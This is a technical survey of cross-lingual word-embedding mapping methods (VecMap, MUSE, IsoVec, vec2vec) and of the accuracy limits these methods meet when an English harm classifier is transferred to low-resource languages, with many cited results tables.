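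This method requires a lot of computation because the sum has n⁴ terms, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for 20,000 words. A shortcut reduces the work to the order of n³ per round, and for large vocabularies Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola match only some of the words and then fit R to the weighted pairs with Procrustes. They report accuracy comparable to the best unsupervised methods of the time. However, *Learning aligned embeddings for semi-supervised word translation using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) reports generally poor accuracy, and suggests that the table that best fits two vocabularies as a whole may still match individual words wrongly.

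### Why distant languages fail

VecMap had a perfect record in earlier tests, but when Vulić and colleagues ran it five times on each of their 210 language pairs, every run scored close to zero for 87 of the pairs (41%). Maps from Korean and Thai failed for all fourteen of the other languages, and maps from Basque failed for ten. None of the pairs included English, so 41% is not an estimate of how often a map into English would fail.

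Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested whether the loop or its starting dictionary caused the failures. The loop worked for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai when given small human-made dictionaries. They then replaced entries at random to make dictionaries of varying quality. The loop did well above a certain quality threshold, but its accuracy fell to almost zero below it. VecMap's first dictionaries were above the threshold for European languages and below it for the distant ones.

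Their paper's summary gives English–Japanese as an example of 0% accuracy, but the detailed results are 1.03% from English into Japanese and 32.67% from Japanese into English, the direction a harm classifier needs. For the other three languages, VecMap scored below 1% in both directions.

Their remedy, iterative dimension reduction, first compresses the 300-dimensional vectors to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the words vary most. VecMap runs on these simpler vectors and translates the 4,000 most frequent words. The translations become the seed dictionary for a run in 100 dimensions, then 200, then 300.

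Li and colleagues also drop the single strongest direction. In the Japanese vectors, this direction accounted for 97% of the variance, and two words had an average cosine of 0.99, so that almost every word looked like every other. Removing it lowered the average to 0.03. The table shows accuracy into English, with the size of the human-made dictionary in brackets:

| From | VecMap | With both changes | With a human-made dictionary |
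|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.0 | 35.3 | 35.2 (74 pairs) |
| Japanese | 32.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 (97 pairs) |
| Vietnamese | 0.7 | 55.5 | 57.8 (110 pairs) |
| Thai | 0.1 | 13.6 | 17.8 (154 pairs) |

For Chinese and Japanese, dropping the strongest direction was enough, and gradually increasing the number of dimensions added nothing. They probably had much the same problem that iterative normalisation fixed for Japanese. Thai needed the gradual increase, and Vietnamese needed both. Overall, the improved start worked about as well as a list of a hundred word translations written by a bilingual speaker.

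### Results with less text

Those four languages all have plenty of text. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, varied both the amount and the kind of text. These are VecMap's precision-at-1 scores from English, with the size of the foreign corpus in running words:

| Foreign text | Size | No pairs | Identical words as pairs | 8,000 dictionary pairs |
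|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi, Wikipedia | 48 million | 20.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Finnish, Wikipedia | 68 million | 19.6 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Farsi, newspaper and web text | 167 million | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Finnish, web crawl | 2.8 billion | 0.0 | 18.6 | 18.9 |

More text did not guarantee success. The method worked on the Finnish Wikipedia but failed completely on a Finnish web crawl about forty times as large, while MUSE scored zero on the Wikipedia and 17.7% on the crawl. Vulić and colleagues also found that a mismatch in subject matter was enough to make VecMap fail. With vectors from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents, the unsupervised method worked only for English–Spanish, and only when both languages used the same kind of text. Seeding it with either 500 translation pairs or the words that are identical in both languages worked in every combination.

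VecMap did poorly on Twitter text, the closest match to the posts that a hate-speech filter screens. Without translation pairs, it scored 8.1% for Spanish, 0.1% for German and zero for Finnish and Farsi. A dictionary of 8,000 pairs raised German only to 3.2%, and Finnish and Farsi stayed below 1%. The vectors themselves must have been poor or too different from the English ones, because a bad first guess cannot explain failures that persist with 8,000 correct pairs. The Twitter corpora were fairly small, at 29 million words for Finnish and 90 million for Farsi.

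Rathnayake, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages*, tested languages that the method was meant to help. They ran the unsupervised VecMap from English into Sinhala, Tamil and Punjabi, and then added up to three improvements at a time, most of them already published:

| Language | Words with vectors (English / other) | VecMap, word2vec | VecMap, fastText | Best combination |
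|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 5,101 / 6,303 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| Tamil | 6,034 / 10,587 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| Punjabi | 47,783 / 68,300 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.4 |

Even these scores are probably too optimistic. The text came from parallel corpora, so the English and foreign halves were translations of each other, although the software did not use the sentence pairing. For Sinhala and Tamil, the program also had only about 6,000 to 11,000 candidate translations, while Conneau and colleagues used 200,000. The method was still fragile. Halving the number of dimensions beforehand lowered the Tamil fastText score from 11.7% to 0.1%, and several other combinations scored exactly zero, failures that a developer with no test dictionary might not notice.

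### Pairs that cost almost nothing

Even without a real dictionary, some translation pairs take almost no effort to collect, such as numerals and the identically spelled words that Smith and colleagues used. Artetxe and colleagues report results for an earlier version of their loop with different seeds. For English–Italian, it scored 39.7% with 5,000 dictionary pairs, 37.3% with 25 pairs and 39.4% with numerals alone. For Finnish, the scores were 28.7%, 28.2% and 26.5%, in the same order.

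Numerals can't be used if they were removed from the text before training, as they were for the fastText vectors that Conneau and colleagues used. In tests by Doval and colleagues, identical words worked as well for Farsi as a dictionary did, although Conneau and colleagues argue that identical words are useless between languages with different alphabets. Farsi pages presumably contain enough names and English terms in Latin letters.

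Vulić and colleagues conclude that fully unsupervised mapping has no clear use. Closely related languages share enough words to form a seed dictionary, and the unsupervised start tends to fail for distant languages. Besides PanLex, they point to ASJP, a database that aims to collect basic word lists for most of the world's languages. The case against unsupervised mapping seems even stronger for a safety filter, because somebody who reads the language has to check whether the filter works, and that person could also write the seed pairs.

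### vec2vec and mini-vec2vec

Pairs really are unavailable in at least one situation, when an attacker steals a database of text vectors but has neither the texts nor the encoder, the model that turned each text into a vector. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that the attacker can still translate the vectors into the space of a known encoder. Each vector represents a whole passage, so there is no fixed vocabulary to match.

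Their system, vec2vec, consists of small neural networks. An input adapter for each encoder (A₁ or A₂) converts its vectors to a common format, a shared network T processes them, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) converts them to one encoder's space. Translating from the first encoder to the second is therefore F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))). Training combines four losses:

- An adversarial loss, as in MUSE, makes translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones, both in the shared space and in the output.
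- A reconstruction loss penalises changes when a vector goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space.
- A cycle-consistency loss penalises changes when a vector goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- A vector-space-preservation loss penalises changes in the similarities between texts.

When Jha and colleagues removed either the third loss, the fourth loss, or the adversarial loss in the shared space, accuracy fell from 91% to zero for the pair of encoders they used for this test. Accuracy here is the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour, among 8,192 candidates, is the correct text's vector.

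Accuracy ranged from 82% to 100% across twenty combinations of five text encoders when each encoder had a million passages and none were shared. For the pair tested with fewer passages on one side, accuracy was still 81% with 50,000 passages but only 1% with 10,000. Training usually took between one and seven days on a graphics processor and was unreliable, with only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders reaching 80%.

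Jha and colleagues also tried simple classification on the translated vectors, which is close to what a harm filter would do. They guessed each tweet's topic by finding the topic label with the nearest vector. The guess was right for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as with the second encoder's own vectors (24% to 34%). The method did worse on medical records, which differ much more from the training passages. When vectors were translated between unrelated encoders, the ten nearest disease labels included a correct one for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% with an encoder's own vectors.

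Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces the neural networks with a nearly orthogonal matrix and goes back to the older recipe of a rough match, Procrustes and refinement:

1. Centre the vectors, scale them to length 1 and sort each encoder's passages into 20 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of clusters by the similarities among their centres, much as in Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Repeat this and the clustering 30 times, since any one match may be wrong.
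3. Describe every passage by its similarities to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 passages from the other encoder whose descriptions are most similar.
4. Fit the matrix to these pairs with Procrustes, and refine it by repeatedly finding new neighbours and fitting again.

This gave 96% to 100% accuracy on the same twenty combinations, using about 26,000 passages per encoder and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The two most difficult encoders needed 30 clusters instead of 20. A rotation therefore seems enough to connect these encoders, and many low-resource languages could supply 26,000 short passages.

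But neither system has been tested across languages. Both were trained on Natural Questions, a collection of English search queries and Wikipedia passages, and Jha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the language of the hidden texts. One encoder, IBM's Granite, is multilingual, but it too received English text. In every experiment, both encoders processed passages from the same English collection, so both received the same mix of topics. A Swahili encoder trained only on Swahili text would differ from an English one in both language and subject matter, and a difference in subject matter alone was enough to make VecMap fail.

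## Whether independently trained spaces have the same shape

Every map described so far depends on the foreign and English spaces having nearly the same shape. If they don't, no rotation can align them, however many seed pairs the developer collects.

Suppose that n foreign words have the vectors y₁, …, yₙ and their English translations have the vectors x₁, …, xₙ. The two sets are isometric if

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

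for every i and j, so that any two words are exactly as far apart as their translations. When both sets have an average of zero, this is precisely the condition for an orthogonal R to fit every pair perfectly.

Researchers turn an embedding space into a graph by making each word a point and drawing lines from it to its nearest neighbours. Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same number of points and the lines connect them in the same way, regardless of the distances between the points.

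No two languages meet either condition exactly, so the methods rely on approximate isomorphism. Marchisio and colleagues point out that language researchers use "isomorphic" loosely to mean "geometrically similar" and treat it as a matter of degree, whereas in mathematics two objects either are isomorphic or aren't.

Embedding spaces for different languages might have similar shapes because people everywhere talk about much the same things, so the words for those things should appear in similar contexts. There are exceptions. For example, the Spanish *dedo* covers both fingers and toes, so no single English word can occupy the same position. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) describes such mismatches as fairly rare.

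### Measuring the similarity

The best-known measure compares graphs by their eigenvalues:

1. Link each word to its nearest neighbours. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of words and 0 elsewhere.
2. Let D be the diagonal matrix that counts each word's links, and compute the Laplacian, L = D − A.
3. Find the eigenvalues of L, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a nonzero solution v, and sort them from largest to smallest.
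4. For each language, count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of their total. Call the smaller of the two counts k.
5. Add up the squared differences: Δ = Σ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)², for i from 1 to k.

Take the words "bread", "knife", "gun" and "rifle", and link each one only to its nearest neighbour. In English, suppose that "bread" is closest to "knife", "knife" to "gun", and "gun" and "rifle" to each other. The graph is then a chain. In the other language, suppose that the word for "knife" is the nearest neighbour of all the other three, which gives a star. In the same word order, the Laplacians are

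L = [1 −1 0 0; −1 2 −1 0; 0 −1 2 −1; 0 0 −1 1]

L′ = [1 −1 0 0; −1 3 −1 −1; 0 −1 1 0; 0 −1 0 1]

The chain has the eigenvalues 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0, and the star has 4, 1, 1 and 0. Both sets add up to 6, so the 90% mark is 5.4. The chain reaches it with two eigenvalues and the star needs three, so k = 2 and

Δ = (3.41 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² ≈ 1.34

Identical graphs have a Δ of zero, but a Δ of zero doesn't guarantee a good map. If the other language's graph were also a chain, but with the words in a different order (knife, bread, rifle, gun), it would have the same eigenvalues as the English graph.

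Relational similarity takes the words' identities into account, so it requires some translation pairs. For every two pairs i and j, it computes cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) in English and cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) in the other language. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of cosines. Isometric sets of unit vectors score 1, but so would a language in which every cosine was half the English one, even though no rotation could align it with English.

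The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is a worst-case measure. For a given rotation R, let H be the larger of

maxₓ minᵧ ‖x − Ry‖ and maxᵧ minₓ ‖x − Ry‖

The Hausdorff distance H is the distance from the most isolated word in either language to its nearest neighbour in the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is the smallest H that any orthogonal map R can achieve. Computing it exactly is impractical, so Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, approximated it for the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. The distance from English was 0.17 for French, 0.20 for Spanish, 0.44 for Russian, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean.

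They conclude that the isometry assumption holds less well as languages become more distantly related. Swedish doesn't fit this pattern. It is much more closely related to English than Russian is, yet its distance was 0.46. These vectors were trained on Wikipedia, and Vulić and colleagues mention that a bot wrote most of the Swedish articles, which may explain the result.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on which words the researchers chose and how they prepared the vectors. In one test by Vulić and colleagues, centring and rescaling the same English and Spanish vectors cut Δ from 411 to 7 and the Gromov-Hausdorff distance from 1.32 to 0.15.

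Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, object that the evidence for the eigenvalue and Gromov-Hausdorff measures came from only eight and ten language pairs. They propose comparing the singular values σᵢ of the two embedding matrices directly, for instance by Σ (log σᵢ − log σ′ᵢ)². Across hundreds of language pairs, their measures predicted word-translation accuracy better than the older two. Like the older measures, theirs ignore which word each vector represents. Whitening would give any two spaces the same singular values, whether or not their words matched.

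### Language, subject matter and training method

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, first applied a strict test, graph isomorphism. They built one graph for the ten most frequent English words and another for their German translations, and the two were not isomorphic. The graphs for the ten most frequent nouns were not isomorphic either. For Spanish, they tried ten random samples of frequent nouns, and the graphs were isomorphic for only one sample.

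They then ran MUSE on eight language pairs, first without translation pairs and then with identically spelled words as seeds. They computed Δ on small samples of words and their translations. The middle columns show precision at 1:

| Pair | No pairs | Identical words as seeds | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
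| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The correlation between Δ and the scores without seed pairs has a magnitude of 0.89, which Søgaard and colleagues call near-perfect. With seed pairs, the magnitude falls to about 0.69, because of cases like Greek, whose map failed without seed pairs but was the fourth best with them. Δ therefore partly predicts whether the unsupervised search will succeed, which matters less to a developer who has a dictionary.

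Søgaard and colleagues suggest morphology, the way a language builds its word forms, as the explanation. Finnish and Estonian are agglutinative (they string many endings together) and have more than ten grammatical cases. Hungarian has both traits and still scored 45%, so they add a second condition. Hungarian, Polish and Turkish mostly mark grammatical relations on the dependent word, such as a verb's object, while the three languages that failed also mark them on the word it depends on, such as the verb. With so few languages, that pattern could easily be a coincidence. About one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek also did as well as Turkish, so a usable map existed that the other runs didn't find.

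They also considered whether a shortage of text explained the failure. Their Finnish Wikipedia had only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish. When they switched to a Finnish web corpus of 1.7 billion words, precision was still 0.0, so they concluded that the amount of text could not be the cause. But the switch also changed the subject matter, apparently on the Finnish side only. Their own English–Spanish maps failed, as VecMap's did, whenever the two languages' texts came from different domains. The amount of text also mattered, since cutting Wikipedia to 1.1 million sentences when both sides used it lowered precision from 81% to 47%.

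The training method can have just as large an effect. FastText can train with skip-gram, which works like the word2vec training described earlier, or with cbow, which predicts a word from its neighbours. With skip-gram for both English and Spanish, precision was 81.9%, and it stayed above 80% when Søgaard and colleagues changed other Spanish settings. With cbow for Spanish and English still on skip-gram, it was zero. The Spanish cbow vectors matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did, so two good spaces for the same language can apparently have quite different shapes. A developer who downloads ready-made vectors should check that both sets come from the same algorithm.

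### Too little text

Vulić and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2018 study, later argued that researchers had put too much blame on differences between languages. Languages unlike English often also have little training text, which produces poor vectors. Across languages, the size of a language's Wikipedia correlated with the accuracy of its map at 0.72.

To separate the two causes, they cut the training data for a large language to the size available for smaller ones. They sampled 10,000 to 15 million sentences from the Spanish Wikipedia, trained vectors on each sample, and mapped them to English vectors trained on the full Wikipedia, using 1,000 or 5,000 seed pairs. A sample of 50,000 sentences (1.3 million words) is about the size of the Amharic, Yoruba or Khmer Wikipedia. Half a million sentences (13.4 million words) is about the size of the Telugu or Afrikaans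 Wikipedia, and ten million (268 million words) is about the size of the Catalan or Ukrainian one.

Accuracy levelled off at one to two million sentences for frequent words and at about ten million for less common ones. Arabic and Japanese showed a similar pattern, with lower accuracy. The rarer slurs and drug names would need about ten million sentences.

Their most convincing test used only English, so language differences can't explain the errors. They mapped an English space trained on a sample of Wikipedia to one trained on all of it, which meant that "knife" only had to map to "knife". Frequent words reached a perfect score only once the sample had a million sentences, and rare words needed five million, which is more than most low-resource Wikipedias contain.

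They also compared Spanish with three languages from regions where people speak Spanish too, so that the Wikipedias might cover similar topics. The score here is mean reciprocal rank. A test word earns 1 if its correct translation comes first in the list of candidates, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and the score is the average. In each cell, Spanish comes first:

| Text | Spanish / Basque | Spanish / Galician | Spanish / Quechua |
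|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 / 0.466 | 0.757 / 0.689 | 0.572 / 0.066 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 / 0.411 | 0.680 / 0.663 | 0.037 / 0.054 |
| Equal size, same topics | 0.663 / 0.420 | 0.669 / 0.671 | 0.081 / 0.060 |
| Same, with endings removed | 0.533 / 0.404 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.052 / 0.041 |

When Spanish was limited to about 409,000 words of text, it was as hard to map as Quechua. This is strong evidence that having so little text is enough to make mapping fail, but we can learn little about Quechua itself from the comparison because both scores are close to zero. Galician and Spanish are so similar that equal scores are unsurprising.

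Basque is the best test of whether language type matters, and it gives only modest support to the view that corpus size explains the differences. The gap between the Spanish and Basque scores was 0.291 with the full Wikipedias. Equalising the amount of text at 14.3 million words narrowed the gap by 0.040, and matching the topics narrowed it by another 0.008. Removing grammatical endings narrowed it by 0.114, but only because the Spanish score fell much more than the Basque one. The remaining 0.129 may come from other differences between the languages. So Vulić and colleagues seem right that most of the variation comes from the amount of text and training when corpora are very small, but their claim seems too strong for medium-sized ones.

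They also stress that vectors from small corpora are under-trained, because researchers usually make the same number of passes through the text for every language, which gives each vector fewer updates when the corpus is small. When they saved Spanish vectors at intervals during training, the later versions mapped better, and relational similarity kept rising after translation accuracy had levelled off. Δ did not improve, however. For frequent words, it was 6.5 after 100 million words of training and 7.0 after six billion. The earliest versions had probably not yet seen the whole corpus, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra passes through a small corpus would help as much as new text.

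The assumption of similar shapes is therefore weakest for the languages that most need the method. More unlabelled text should help, and it is much easier to collect than harm labels. But it has to cover similar subjects to the English text, and it may not remove the effects of grammar. *Edeflip* (2025), a study of English–Yoruba translation, also found that the quality of the vectors and their normalisation affect accuracy. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) still uses a dictionary and an orthogonal map, but relaxes the assumption of isomorphism.

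### Training the spaces to be more alike

If separate training produces different shapes, one solution is to train the two languages together. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, did this with word-aligned parallel text, training a model to predict each word's neighbours in both languages. They compared this with training each language separately on the same text and then aligning the spaces with unsupervised VecMap. For Finnish and English, joint training reduced Δ from 115.9 to 28.9 and raised precision at 1 from 56.8% to 85.2%. For Spanish and English, precision rose only from 89.0% to 92.4%.

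Joint training made Finnish about as similar to English as Spanish, German and Italian were, so the differences between the languages can be overcome. But joint training used sentence pairs that weren't used to fit the map. The English side of the Finnish corpus had 55 million words, and a developer with that much parallel text could train a translation system instead.

IsoVec, from Marchisio and colleagues, needs much less. It keeps the English space fixed and trains the other language with the loss

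(1 − β) × (word2vec loss) + β × (isomorphism loss)

where β sets how strongly the program pulls the new space towards the English shape. In the most successful version, the program repeatedly solves the Procrustes problem for the seed pairs and penalises the distances that remain. Each seed word also starts with its translation's English vector. It needs only the same 6,000 or more seed pairs as the map. Two other versions use no pairs and penalise differences in sorted cosines or in eigenvalues.

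With seed pairs, IsoVec raised precision at 1 by 1.7 points for Bengali, 2.7 for Ukrainian and 0.2 for Tamil. The gains were larger when the foreign text was news and the English text came from a general web crawl:

| Language | Ordinary training, with pairs | IsoVec, with pairs | Ordinary training, no pairs | IsoVec, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 10.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Ukrainian | 10.0 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
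| Tamil | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

IsoVec repairs most of the damage from mismatched text. This is useful because developers seldom find matching text in a small language. But even the best of these maps translates fewer than one word in five correctly. The main limit is probably the small amount of foreign text, and a better loss function cannot add information missing from that text.

The experiments also cast doubt on the measures. Within each language, the versions of IsoVec with higher relational similarity did not translate better, and for Ukrainian and Tamil they tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.54). One version that maximised relational similarity for Ukrainian raised it from 0.26 to 0.53, but translated less accurately than the best version, whose similarity was only 0.38. When the three languages were pooled, a larger Gromov-Hausdorff distance was even associated with higher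 precision. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the measures can distinguish very different spaces but not similar ones. They are therefore unlikely to show a developer which of two maps for the same language is better.

### What word-translation scores leave out

Nearly all the precision figures so far come from the word-translation test, known as bilingual lexicon induction (BLI). The standard test dictionaries, which Conneau and colleagues released with MUSE, contain mostly common words.

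In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) examined twelve of these dictionaries. On average, the test sets contain 53% of the forms of each noun they include, but only 3% of the forms of each verb. About 20% of the test words are forms of a word in the training dictionary, which makes them easier to translate. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore built dictionaries with nearly all the forms of each word, for 40 pairs of related languages. Precision from Catalan to Portuguese was 83% for the 10,000 most frequent words and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

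Some grammatical forms were far harder than others. From French to Spanish, accuracy was about 50% for infinitives but only 2% for plural commands. From Polish to Czech, it was 45% and 8% for the same two forms. People often phrase requests to an AI system as commands, but encyclopaedia articles contain very few. Vectors trained on Wikipedia may therefore be worst at the verb forms that are most common in the requests that a harm filter checks.

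Names also distort the scores, and translating them correctly does little for a harm filter. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, found that about a quarter of the entries in the MUSE test sets for five languages were proper nouns. For a shared set of 279 names, precision from English was 89% into German and 51% into Danish, perhaps because the German Wikipedia overlaps more with the English one. With vectors trained on text other than Wikipedia, precision from German to English fell from 83% to 38% for names, but only from 69% to 64% for common nouns.

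BLI can also be too strict. A dictionary may list only one form of the right word, so all the other forms count as mistakes. RCSLS originally scored 6.7 points higher than VecMap on English to Bulgarian, but the lead shrank to 0.1 points after Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the answers by hand.

The problem is worse in languages with many word forms. When Wickramasinghe and de Silva (2025), in *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure*, accepted any Sinhala answer with the same stem as the listed translation, English-to-Sinhala accuracy rose from 21.5% to 30.7% with the same map. The more lenient measure is probably more relevant for a harm classifier, because "kill" and "killed" should get similar harm scores.

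They also compared mapped fastText vectors with LaBSE, a multilingual model that places many languages in one space. On the standard English–Sinhala test, the mapped vectors scored 15.3% and LaBSE scored 4.5%. But the Sinhala vocabulary contained many stray words in Latin letters, and LaBSE often chose one of those, presumably in many cases the English word itself. Removing these words raised LaBSE's score to 46.6% and left the mapped vectors at 15.3%, which reversed the ranking although neither space had changed. VecMap also scored much higher from Sinhala to English, the direction in which a harm classifier works, than from English to Sinhala (45.7% compared with 13.2%).

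Words with several senses are also a difficulty, because word2vec and fastText give each word only one vector. A translation usually counts as correct if it matches any sense in the dictionary. *Cross-Lingual Contextual Word Embeddings Mapping With Multi-Sense Words In Mind* (2019) found, for four English words that each have unrelated meanings, that averaging a word's contextual vectors over all its uses gave a point close to its most frequent sense. If most uses of "shoot" in a corpus are about photography or football, its single vector will mostly reflect those senses, and even a map that translates it perfectly will carry over little of the violent meaning.

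Document classification is another task where vectors that translate better can perform worse. *Why Overfitting Isn't Always Bad* (2020) adjusted vectors after mapping so that they fitted every pair in the training dictionary. This lowered translation accuracy on new test words, but a document classifier trained on English and applied to other languages did better with the adjusted vectors.

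## What an imperfect map does to a harm classifier

A linear harm classifier makes much less use of the map than a word-translation test does. It takes a mapped vector Ry and computes w · (Ry) + b, and moving R to the other side of the dot product gives

w · (Ry) + b = (Rᵀw) · y + b

The right-hand side is a classifier for unmapped Swahili vectors, with weights Rᵀw. Mapping every Swahili text into the English space is therefore the same as moving the English weights into the Swahili space once. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, move classifiers between language models this way and call the rule the probe law. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already moved classifiers from a small language model to a larger one without retraining them, and the moved classifiers beat chance on most datasets.

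### One direction out of 300

A rotation R in 300 dimensions has 44,850 adjustable numbers, but the classifier's scores depend on R only through the 300 numbers in Rᵀw. Following R with another rotation Q that leaves w fixed and scrambles the other 299 dimensions would leave every text's harm score unchanged, because (QR)ᵀw = RᵀQᵀw = Rᵀw, although hardly any word would still land near its translation.

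So the classifier can transfer if one direction in the Swahili space sorts texts by harm and R recovers it, even if the two spaces have different shapes. But without harm labels, the only way to find that direction is to fit R to words or sentences in general, and those fits depend on the spaces having similar shapes.

Let x be the vector of the text's English translation. The map changes the text's score by

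w · (Ry − x)

This error flips the decision only if it pushes the score towards the threshold by more than the text's margin, which is the distance between its English score and the threshold. An error in a random direction would hardly matter, since in 300 dimensions only about 1/√300, or 6%, of its length typically lies along w. Real errors are not random, but many still barely change the score. For example, a word for "kill" that lands next to "murder" counts as a mistranslation, but its harm score is probably about right.

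Sadeghi and Becker's results show that a classifier can still work well when the map is inaccurate. They fitted linear maps between three language models on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved classifiers for truthfulness and for sentiment from each model to the others. The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the texts to be classified, compared with 48% to 70% for neutral text. Still, the classifiers kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example (for a filter, a harmful text) scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. These percentages slightly overstate how well the classifiers transferred, because the models' own classifiers were close to the maximum score. On a scale without a maximum, the moved classifiers kept 65% to 79%. Both models in each pair also read the same texts, so the experiment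 didn't test the differences in language and subject matter that a Swahili map would face.

If harmful and harmless texts form two round clouds whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, the best direction for separating them gives an AUROC of 0.96. A direction 30 degrees off gives 0.94, and one 60 degrees off gives 0.81. Real clouds are not round, and the AUROC falls further when the error is towards a direction in which all texts vary a lot. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best classifiers allowed for the spread within each class and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Using the line between the two centres instead lowered it to between 0.60 and 0.89.

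### A better fit with worse scores

The quarter-turn example shows how average fit and harm scores can come apart. Give the English classifier the weights w = (0.8, 0.6), leave out b, and flag any word that scores above 0.5. For the quarter turn, Rᵀw = (−0.6, 0.8). The first foreign word, y₁ = (0, 1), scores 0.8 and the second, y₂ = (−1, 0), scores 0.6, exactly like their English translations. The third word lands 1.41 away from its translation, but most of that error is at right angles to w, and its score is only off by 0.2. These are the scores under all three maps from the example:

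| | English score | Quarter turn | Rotation fitted to all three pairs | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Word 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Word 3 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.70 |
| Total squared distance | | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

The rotation fitted to all three pairs has a smaller total error than the quarter turn, but it gives worse scores for all three words. It also causes the only wrong decision, in which the classifier misses word 2. That word lands just 0.46 from its translation, but nearly all of the error lies along w.

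Least squares has the smallest score errors here because its weights, Wᵀw, predict the seed words' English harm scores from their foreign vectors with the smallest total squared error of any linear map. Least squares may not do as well on new words, as its failure with Smith and colleagues' rough dictionary suggests.

Studies of real tasks also find that a general measure of fit is a poor guide to how well a map will perform. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation between language models had a larger average error than a less restricted map (0.69 against 0.44) but was better at finding translations. Glavaš and colleagues compared mapping methods on word translation and on sorting TED talks by topic, and scores on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.39. RCSLS, the unrestricted method that translates words best, also did best at sorting talks,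 with an average F1 of 51 against 27 for Procrustes. Procrustes does better in natural language inference, but harm classification with averaged vectors seems closer to sorting by topic, since both depend mostly on which words appear.

A developer can measure the relevant error directly, without harm labels in the new language, by using translated words or sentences held out from fitting the map. The developer computes w · (Ry − x) for each pair and looks in particular at pairs whose English half scores high.

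### When the harmful words are the exceptions

Suppose a map handles a vocabulary of 200,000 words well, except for 200 slurs and names of drugs and weapons. Its average accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the classifier misses much of the harmful text it is supposed to catch.

Errors tend to cluster by region of the embedding space. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) fitted one shared English–German map to seven regions of the English space, and a separate map to each region. Each region consisted of the words most similar to an anchor word such as "antibiotic" or "dinosaur". With the shared map, the correct translation was among the top ten candidates for 74% of test words around "orchids" but only 39% around "copenhagen". The separate maps did better in all seven regions, reaching 67% around "copenhagen",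 but they did poorly in distant regions. The map for "multivitamins" scored 15% around "dinosaur", where the local map scored 77%. These maps were not rotations. A rotation has less freedom to adapt to one region at the expense of another, but a single rotation still can't fit every region if the best maps for different regions really differ.

A map needs abusive words in its seed dictionary to align them well, but general dictionaries contain few. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021), in *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings*, looked up one vulgar English word for the female genitals and found two Spanish equivalents in the MUSE dictionary and eleven in Hurtlex, a multilingual lexicon of offensive words. The eleven include *conejo* (rabbit) and *almeja* (clam). In vectors trained on Wikipedia, *conejo* will be near other animals, so even a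 perfect map would match it to the harmless English word *rabbit*.

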